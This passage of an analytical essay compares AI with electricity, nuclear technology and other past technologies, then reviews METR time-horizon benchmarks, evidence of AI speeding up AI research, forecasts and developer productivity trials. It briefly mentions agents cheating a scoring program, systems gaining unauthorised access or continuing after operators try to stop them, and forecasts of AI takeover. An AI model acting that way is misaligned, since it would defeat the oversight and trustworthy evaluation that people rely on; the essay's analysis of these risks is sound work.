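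One of Ding's cases is the rise of the United States in the late nineteenth century. American manufacturers spread machine tools and interchangeable parts from gunmaking to sewing machines, bicycles and other products, although Germany led in chemicals and American science still trailed Europe's. Ding attributes this spread to what he calls skill infrastructure. American colleges and technical institutes trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers and kept close ties with industry, and engineering societies agreed on standards that let different trades use the same parts and methods. A century later, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many observers expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, Ding argues, because American firms and universities spread computing and computing skills more widely.

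*Techno-industrial Policy for New Infrastructure* (Ding 2022), an earlier paper, gives the clearest account of the mechanism and applies it to Chinese AI policy. The firm that develops a general-purpose technology cannot develop all its uses, because other firms hold the necessary data, equipment and skills. A company with an excellent learning algorithm, for example, has no hospital records or factory sensors. Governments that want the technology to spread should therefore help its developers and users coordinate, through common standards and open exchange of information. For a jet engine or a specialised chip component, the same openness might just give away secrets. Ding also expects civilian demand to matter more than military demand, although he cites a study by Vernon Ruttan that found military buying important to the development of six technologies. As a counterexample, he notes that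 electricity developed in the United States without depending on military buying.

Few contests of this kind have occurred, and each has several plausible explanations. The United States, for example, also had a huge home market, abundant raw materials and, until 1914, a steady supply of immigrant labour. Ding's cases are good evidence that a lead in invention does not guarantee a lead in productivity. They are weaker evidence about military power, because a weapon can change the balance between states without spreading through any civilian industry. The claim that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage concerns military power.

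### Safety rules after disasters

New technologies brought new dangers as they spread, and governments generally acted after many people had died. The table gives American examples. The delays are measured from different events, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Technology | Main harm | Federal law | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | Boiler explosions | 1852: boiler tests, licences for engineers and pilots | 45 years after regular service began |
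| Food | Filth, adulteration, false labels | 1906: meat inspection, ban on adulterated or mislabelled food | 26 years after a proposed national law failed |
| Aircraft | Crashes | 1926: licences for pilots, certification of aircraft | 23 years after the first powered flight |
| Medicines | Poisoning | 1938: evidence of safety before sale | Less than a year after a mass poisoning |
| Cars | Crashes | 1966: national safety standards for vehicles | 58 years after the first Model T |

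Congress's first attempt to make steamboats safer failed. In 1838 an explosion aboard the *Moselle* killed more than 100 people near Cincinnati, and Congress ordered inspections the same year. But the law did not define a safe boiler or specify what an engineer had to know, and the explosions continued. A law passed in 1852 added tests, licences and a corps of federal inspectors, but it didn't end the danger. In 1865 the boilers of the *Sultana* exploded and killed more than 1,000 people.

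Legislators had evidence of problems with food long before they passed a law. After a food and drug bill failed in 1880, members of Congress introduced more than 100 others over the next 25 years. Then Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* horrified the public with its description of Chicago's meatpacking plants, and Congress passed two major laws within months. Politics had been the obstacle. Slower technological change would not have helped, because meatpacking was not advancing faster than people could understand it.

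Narayanan and Kapoor explain such cases as market failures. Passengers and shoppers cannot judge the safety of a boiler or a sausage, so a careless firm can undercut a careful one. Once the state makes firms bear the cost of poor safety, through inspections, liability or honest labels, they stop competing to cut corners. They think self-driving cars are repeating this history in a milder form. Cruise expanded aggressively, had worse safety results than its rival Waymo and lost its licence, which was a large part of why it fell behind. Regulators of automated trading also acted quickly after a sudden crash in share prices in 2010, adding automatic halts. Narayanan and Kapoor's contrasting example is social media, whose harms are hard to trace to a particular design, so companies suffered little for them and regulators acted slowly.

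Harm from many AI products could be harder to notice than a steamboat accident, and more like harm from social media. When a boiler explodes, there is little doubt about what failed, but a chatbot's bad advice may leave no trace outside one person's conversation.

With medicines, the US government began to regulate before harm occurred rather than after. In 1937 a company sold a liquid antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous solvent without testing its safety, and more than 100 people died. A 1938 law required makers to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for more data, and she had still not approved it when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies.

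Precaution has been ordinary American law for new medicines for almost 90 years. Yet *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay in defence of the normal-technology view, treats a restriction as more "extraordinary" if it responds to expected harm rather than harm that has occurred, though it allows that precaution is sometimes justified. Several normal technologies already need permission before anyone may sell them, so even if AI is normal technology, it doesn't follow that governments should regulate it only after something goes wrong.

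The record is also less reassuring than a list of successful laws suggests, because in every case enough people and institutions survived the early disasters to learn from them. Someone who fears a single failure from which nobody could recover may accept this history and reply that it could not have included such a failure.

### Nuclear technology

People who fear that kind of failure usually compare AI with nuclear weapons, which governments did not leave to ordinary safety law. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, but only nine have them today. The treaty was one cause, and another was the protection that the United States and the Soviet Union gave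 their allies.

Controls on nuclear weapons were partly enforceable, according to *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical input that is hard to replace. The alternative, plutonium, needs reactors and plants to process their fuel. Inspectors can weigh these materials and check the quantities against records, and every additional bomb needs its own supply. Even so, enforcement took decades of diplomacy, continuing expense and sometimes military confrontation.

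The essay argues that AI has no equivalent bottleneck because the main techniques are widely known and rival states can match the best systems within months. It also argues that export controls on chips are unlikely to keep dangerous capabilities scarce, because companies sell access to their leading models and others publish models for anyone to download.

That argument is stronger against controlling finished models than against controlling their development. Developers depend on chips from a few companies, and to that extent chips resemble uranium. But a trained model is a file, and anyone who obtains a copy can make more at almost no cost. The amount of hardware needed for a given capability also shrinks over time, whereas physics fixes how much uranium a bomb requires. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as implied by the estimates Cunningham and colleagues use, a model that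 needs 10,000 chips today would need about 40 in five years. Counting chips could delay the spread of a given capability, but regulators would then have to monitor ever smaller groups of machines.

Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power is the right comparison for AI accidents. They argue that states raced to build bombs but not reactors because a country that neglects reactor safety suffers most of the consequences itself. Public fear of accidents then severely limited the nuclear power industry in many countries. Their argument is weakened by the fact that reactor accidents can also harm other countries. Fallout from Chernobyl reached much of Europe in 1986, and faulty software can cross borders more easily than fallout. Their comparison also leaves out military uses, even though the nuclear race was over weapons.

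### Whether AI belongs with electricity

Each of these comparisons places AI in a reference class, a group of supposedly similar things, and predicts from how that group behaved. Critics of the normal-technology view object that electricity is the wrong comparison. Factories gained little from electric motors until people worked out new layouts, whereas a capable AI system might propose the new layout, write the software for it and train the staff. If it could also do research, it could improve its own design. The slow steps in David's account were slow because people had to do them, so a technology that can do them itself might not face the same delay.

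A related criticism is that slow adoption is evidence about institutions and very little about the technology they are adopting. A hospital might take 20 years to change its procedures whether the new technology was a better filing system or a machine that outthinks its doctors. Past forecasts of a complete break with history were wrong, but if that were enough to dismiss new ones, nobody could ever recognise a real break in advance. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* reports the argument of the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts that AI has so far looked normal in the labour market but thinks its risks are abnormal because new abilities emerge that its developers did not foresee.

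Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI research to become automated only gradually, reply that an organisation will not give a system authority over anything important until it has proved reliable in less important work. Their view also has some historical support. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, machine tools made better machine tools, and engineers have long used computers to design computers. None of these feedback loops accelerated out of control. But each needed skilled people at every step, and the critics argue that a loop in which AI improves AI may not need them.

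Evidence that AI is a general-purpose technology does not help us choose between superintelligence and more limited AI, because the label fits both. Ding cites studies that looked for general-purpose technologies in patents and job advertisements. One, using patents from 2005 to 2010, ranked image analysis sixth among technological classes, behind television, telecommunications and others. These methods look for the label's defining features, on which an autonomous AI researcher and an ordinary tool could score equally well. Economists have also applied the label broadly, including to lasers, railways and the factory system, and David and Wright worry that history may be too short to contain so many separate revolutions.

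The choice of comparison should depend on the question. Electrification is relevant to how soon AI makes firms more productive, because firms still have to reorganise to use it well. It is a poor guide to misuse, as *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* acknowledges, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt the technology. The essay's argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. Neither the electric motor nor the nuclear bomb is a close match for AI systems that might escape control, because neither could pursue a goal.

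Which firms gain from AI, and how soon, would help show whether it is spreading as the electric motor did. If it is, firms that add AI to their old procedures will gain little, and the large gains will go to firms that rebuild around it over several years. If AI can do the rebuilding, late adopters should catch up quickly, and the time between buying a system and measuring a gain should shrink with each new generation. Counting AI users cannot distinguish these cases, just as counting motors in 1900 would not have shown how many were still turning the old shafts.

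Self-sustaining acceleration in research, which Cunningham and colleagues describe and no earlier technology produced, would be a strong sign that AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies. For control, the comparison depends on what happens when a system fails. An engineer could stop a runaway motor by cutting the current, and the motor could not obtain another supply. If AI systems repeatedly gained access that nobody had given them, or kept working after their operators tried to stop them, electricity would be a bad guide to their dangers, even if offices were still taking decades to reorganise.

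## Capability tests and forecasts

The comparison with electricity depends partly on how capable AI becomes and how soon. Researchers track this with benchmarks, and models have mastered some of the hardest very quickly. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on it rose from about 10 per cent to about 25 per cent between January and October 2025. The best score on its hardest tier, which Epoch AI launched in July 2025, was initially about 5 per cent. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on that tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch had meanwhile corrected faulty problems and cut the tier from 50 problems to 43, so the scores are not strictly comparable,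 but these changes are far too small to explain the rise.

A test on which models score 98 per cent cannot measure much further progress. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach this point, called saturation, within two years, and that test questions have leaked into training data. Scores are also hard to interpret, because 25 per cent on a mathematics test reveals little about a model's ability to do other kinds of work. METR, a non-profit organisation in California that evaluates AI models, tries to address this problem of interpretation by expressing ability as human working time.

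### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR tests agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a series of actions. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) uses task length as its measure of difficulty because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with the skills needed for any single step.

The current collection has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has a clear goal, and a program can check whether the agent reached it. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to try them and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring program. Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's results:

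probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. METR (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

If an agent has a 50 per cent horizon of four hours and β is 1, its 80 per cent horizon is one hour and its 99 per cent horizon is under two and a half minutes. If β is 0.5, the 80 per cent horizon falls to 15 minutes. An agent with a long 50 per cent horizon may therefore be reliable only on short tasks. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result.

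METR (2026), a note on the method's limitations by one of its main developers, explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work alone, as people often assume. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so an agent does not have an even chance at every task as long as its horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The people METR times are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

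### The trend and its margin of error

The table gives METR's estimates for some of the leading models. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the others come from METR (2026), published in January.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
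| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In March METR corrected a curve-fitting error that had made the January figures for recent models up to about 20 per cent too high. The correction makes little difference to the trend. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every 196 days. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days, and since 2024 about every 89 days.

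The last of these numbers is the least reliable. When METR replaced its earlier collection of 170 tasks, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose 55 per cent and that of one version of GPT-4 fell 57 per cent, although the models had not changed. The switch shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Long tasks are also scarce. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, which included the estimated horizons of most leading models in 2025. The newer collection has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR has timed people on only five of them and relies on estimates for the rest.

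Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few failures for METR to estimate the model's limit. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact. In May, METR added an early version of the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

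An outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in METR's human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons changed more. For instance, counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that many people fail. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and could change the doubling time.

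Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the assumption behind METR's curve that multiplying a task's length by ten always adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid rise in time horizons between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may therefore reflect how little difficulty increases over that range. The finding also makes the later gains more impressive, because each doubling was harder to achieve.

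Together, these checks support the claim that the horizon has grown exponentially, with a doubling time measured in months, but they do not justify precise comparisons between neighbouring models or confident statements about whether the best model of mid-2026 could manage a 20-hour task or a 60-hour one.

### What a test score leaves out

A measurement can be statistically sound and still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists say a test has construct validity when it measures what people take it to measure. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the bar exam, on which GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent. The exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, and language models are good at recalling and applying what they have memorised. It tests much less of lawyers' daily work. Automating the drafting of court filings would change the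 profession far more than automating the sorting of requests by area of law. But drafting is harder to test because good lawyers disagree about strategy, so there is no single right answer as there is for sorting. Narayanan and Kapoor think that, in general, the easier a task is to test, the less it resembles the work that defines a profession.

They also describe a case in which a misleading test affected patients. The medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already recognised, which did not help doctors who had not yet recognised it.

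METR's longer tasks answer part of this objection. An agent that does the equivalent of a day's work repairing a complicated program can't rely on recalling facts, because it has to plan, notice its mistakes and try something else. But a longer task is no more like a court filing if a program still decides whether the answer is right. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists other differences from real work, most of which METR acknowledged. The tasks never require an agent to deal with other agents, and they rarely penalize mistakes or require the agent to ration a limited resource.

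When METR rated its tasks for such complications, no model in the original study succeeded at more than 30 per cent of the messier half. Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result. Those models are now far out of date, so the figure does not apply to current ones, but the underlying weakness outlasted them. METR later found that agents' results fall substantially when people judge the whole product instead of running automatic checks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that ability outside software also grew exponentially, but that time horizons differed widely between fields.

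METR addressed the objection more directly in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, the exponential trend continued for some abilities, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new kind of test and said the results did not surprise him.

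The likely reason is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, gets a reward if it works and becomes more likely to do it again. This is easy to arrange when a computer can check the answer, but harder when success is vague or takes years to confirm, as in choosing a direction for research.

The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, and Anthropic has reportedly since shortened it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If this account is correct, construct validity is hardly a concern, because mathematicians wanted the proof itself rather than a proxy for something else. The same roundup mentions several models newer than any in the table above, including OpenAI's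 Astra 6.2 and Google's Gemini Neon.

The objection is therefore stronger for law than for AI research. Much of what AI researchers want is easy to check, such as whether a program runs faster or whether a model trained with the same compute makes fewer errors. A system could become very good at this work while remaining a poor legal strategist. Someone would still need to decide which experiments should get the chips, and METR's newest results suggest that models are weakest at decisions like that.

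### AI's part in AI research

AI companies can observe how their own systems perform on real research, which no outside benchmark can reproduce. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed research tasks without help in March and October 2026. The first two rows of the table give these estimates. The last two apply METR's formula, treating the tasks as three and six hours long. Those two rows are rough because the curve is fitted to only two points.

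| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 54 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The 50 per cent horizon more than doubled in seven months, close to the pace METR has measured, but the 80 per cent horizon hardly changed. Agents became much better at long tasks, but the fitted curve of success against task length became flatter. This suggests that many of the remaining failures have little to do with length and may instead come from problems such as unclear requests or faulty tools, which can affect even ten-minute tasks.

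Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using the 80 per cent figures, that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He puts the 80 per cent horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for impossible requests and faulty tools, and at about 9 minutes for Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. METR's researchers had expected a gap, because an expert in a field may work up to ten times as fast as the people they time, but this gap is much wider.

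Naam is right that the gap is large. Whether it is growing depends on the success rate used to measure it, and the right rate depends on how the work gets checked. An agent that succeeds half the time saves a lot of labour if a researcher can see at a glance whether an experiment ran, but even an 80 per cent success rate is too low if nobody will check the result.

Success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent that involved launching one, and 25 per cent that involved writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that the agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work they present as finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to fix. Even so, the median OpenAI researcher said they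 would trade 30 per cent of their team's compute to keep the best agents for three months or, in answer to a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff.

None of these figures shows how much faster the models themselves improve. Anthropic publishes an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and leading a task does not necessarily speed up the whole research programme. A better measure would compare the pace of progress before and after AI began to help.

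METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main results. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated that progress had become about twice as fast, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It was sure that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and it attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. In informal polls, employees said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR gave this very little weight.

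This is the strongest public evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, but outsiders can check only part of it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. The estimate could be too low, however, if AI takes over more kinds of research and the pace keeps rising.

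The result matters for a promise by Anthropic. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) explains that the company has set a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor its own development more closely. In August, Anthropic did not believe it had reached the threshold. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company's technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 estimated the speed-up at 1.5-fold or more, and a later report on Haiku 5.5 estimated it at about 1.7-fold. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already passed the threshold.

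That conclusion depends on what counts. If AI caused 80 per cent of a rise from 1 to 1.9, it alone would have brought the pace to about 1.7, short of a doubling, although the margin of error easily includes one. Even a doubled pace would not in itself be the self-sustaining acceleration Cunningham and colleagues describe.

Independent evidence on open-ended research points to the same weakness as METR's November tests. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, but they show that an agent can do every technical step of a project and still not produce research that specialists accept.

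### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Tests could in principle refute both predictions, which rest on their view that trained people already come close to the limit that chance sets. They specify that the trained people in the comparison should preferably work in teams and use simple automated tools. They also say they do not know how much to allow for minor human failings, such as poor calibration in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion.

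The argument behind the forecasting prediction also makes it hard to test. Suppose an election has a 60 per cent chance of going one way. A perfect forecaster says 60 per cent and a mediocre one says 50. Forecasters often score themselves by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. On average, the perfect forecaster scores 0.24 and the mediocre one 0.25, where lower is better. Because luck varies from question to question, a contest would need nearly 400 such questions to show clearly which forecaster is better. A tie between AI and people over a few dozen questions therefore cannot show that people have reached the limit of forecasting accuracy, and a narrow win for either side proves little.

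A test of persuasion can produce results within days, but it is difficult to design one that shows whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise an earlier study in which AI tried to persuade people to donate a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity by choice, so success in that study does not show that AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

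*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) has since reported stronger results. AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This does not strictly refute the prediction, because a donor may be glad to have given, but it weakens the reasoning behind it. If professional canvassers had been close to the limit of persuasion, no system could have done nearly three times as well. Anyone who still expects people to resist AI when their own interests are at stake has to explain why self-interest would remove so large an advantage, and ethical limits on experiments will make that difficult to study.

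### Grading *AI 2027* and other forecasts

*AI 2027*, published in 2025, is the best-known scenario for rapid progress towards superintelligence. It overestimated the length of the tasks that AI would be able to complete by now. Naam reports that it predicted systems would be completing software tasks that take people months, measured on METR's scale. Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolating from Anthropic's index, estimates that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, or about one working week. Naam calculates that, for real research tasks, the scenario overstated the length by a factor of more than 100. *AI 2027* had warned that benchmark tasks and real ones might differ greatly, so the comparison with Todd's estimate is fairer.

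The scenario has done better on the speed of AI research. Zvi says METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. The two grades are compatible because systems with a time horizon of about a working week seem to have sped up research as much as *AI 2027* predicted for systems with far longer horizons, mainly by assisting researchers. METR's finding that Anthropic's staff use the models more as assistants than as replacements fits this explanation. The scenario's most dramatic events, including the arrival of superintelligence, come later, so nobody can grade them yet.

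Less dramatic forecasts have also missed, often by underestimating progress. In January 2026 Cotra expected the longest 50 per cent horizon to be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range from 15 to 40. By early March Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and she judged her forecast much too conservative. Extending METR's long-run trend would have given an even lower forecast of somewhat less than 20 hours. According to Zvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

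METR's report on Anthropic led several forecasters to expect faster progress. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, lower than the estimate from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It also reports that the researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. These forecasters deserve attention, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were all reacting to the same report, and most of its key evidence is secret.

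### Surveys of experts

Surveys draw on many more people, and their results depend heavily on the question. The 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss gave 2047 as the median year for machines that outperform people at every task. Its median for full automation of labour, which requires employers to adopt the machines as well as researchers to build them, was 2116. Sarma and colleagues add that asking the question differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

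Both medians had moved much earlier since a survey the year before, from 2060 to 2047 and from 2164 to 2116. Prediction markets and models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s, but they often use definitions that are easier to meet. One question on the forecasting site Metaculus, for example, defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave it a 95 per cent chance by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor object that an exam is no better a guide to economic effects here than it was in law. Forecasters choose such definitions because someone must be able to judge whether the event has occurred, so the questions that are easiest to settle are often the least informative.

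The 69-year gap between the survey's two medians is probably too large to take literally. Taken literally, it would support the normal-technology view, because it would suggest that many researchers expect a very long delay between building capable machines and using them for all work. But employers would be under strong pressure to use a machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people, and respondents may have pictured something more remote when they read "labour" than when they read "tasks". The survey also predates every model in METR's table except GPT-4. Newer surveys would not necessarily bring agreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

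## Workplace trials and adoption data

Experts who disagree about the future of AI can still measure how it affects people's work now. The evidence comes from randomised trials, records of what people produced before and after they adopted AI, and surveys of how much they use it. Most of the evidence comes from software development, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record their work in detail. Software is probably also a favourable case for AI.

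### Randomised trials

Randomised trials assign access to AI by chance, either to people or to tasks, so differences in skill and enthusiasm should even out. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Each gave a randomly chosen group of developers an assistant that suggested code as they typed. Among 4,867 developers, those using the tool completed 26 per cent more tasks, though the margin of error around that estimate extends from about 6 to 46 per cent. Less experienced developers gained more.

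In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers, who completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers had predicted that AI would reduce their completion time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20 per cent.

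The slowdown is out of date, since participants mostly used models with time horizons of an hour or less. The gap between how much they thought AI helped and its measured effect matters more today, because much of the other evidence on AI at work comes from asking people how much it helps them.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 developers from its earlier trial, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. It is the closest thing to a current trial, but METR (2026) considers the results unreliable. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18 per cent less time (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and the new developers 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero.

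The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

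METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than its figures show. That assumes developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, which the first trial gave some reason to doubt. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) uses METR's data to compare developers' expectations with results. The speed-up was 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, against 6 per cent overall. Their expectations were therefore somewhat informative, but AI would need to have a much bigger effect on the missing tasks to turn this modest overall gain into a dramatic one.

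Self-reported gains are far higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in the value of the work was smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times, presumably because people also use AI for jobs they would once have skipped. For March 2025, around the time of the trial that found a slowdown, participants put the gain in value at 1.3 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about that trial.

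### From code written to software used

Company records include people who would never agree to give up AI, but unlike in a randomized trial, AI use is not assigned by chance. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a package of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging adds it to the product.

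By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. AI did not necessarily cause all of that increase. The study's preferred estimate is a more cautious 1.46 times, based on comparing each developer's output before and after adoption with that of colleagues in the same months. Two other standard methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average effects since adoption of 14 and 18 per cent, and neither result was statistically conclusive. Those methods treat the steep company-wide rise of early 2026 as an effect of the period rather than of AI, so they probably understate AI's effect.

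The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests and only 1.5 times as many human reviewers. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Developers did not reverse a larger share of their changes, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, although code that works now can still be hard to maintain.

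Adopting AI tools raised output by 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12 per cent in older ones, though the second figure is uncertain. Electric motors similarly helped new factories more than old ones. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and encouraged staff to experiment, so the researchers regard their results as an upper bound, not an industry average.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the gain at stages after the pull request. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. They added up the effects of autocomplete, of agents that work alongside a developer and of agents that work alone. The table shows the combined effect for developers whose output at each stage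 was 100 before they adopted any of these tools.

| Stage | Output after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 1,730 |
| Files changed | 390 |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 280 |
| Pull requests | 250 |
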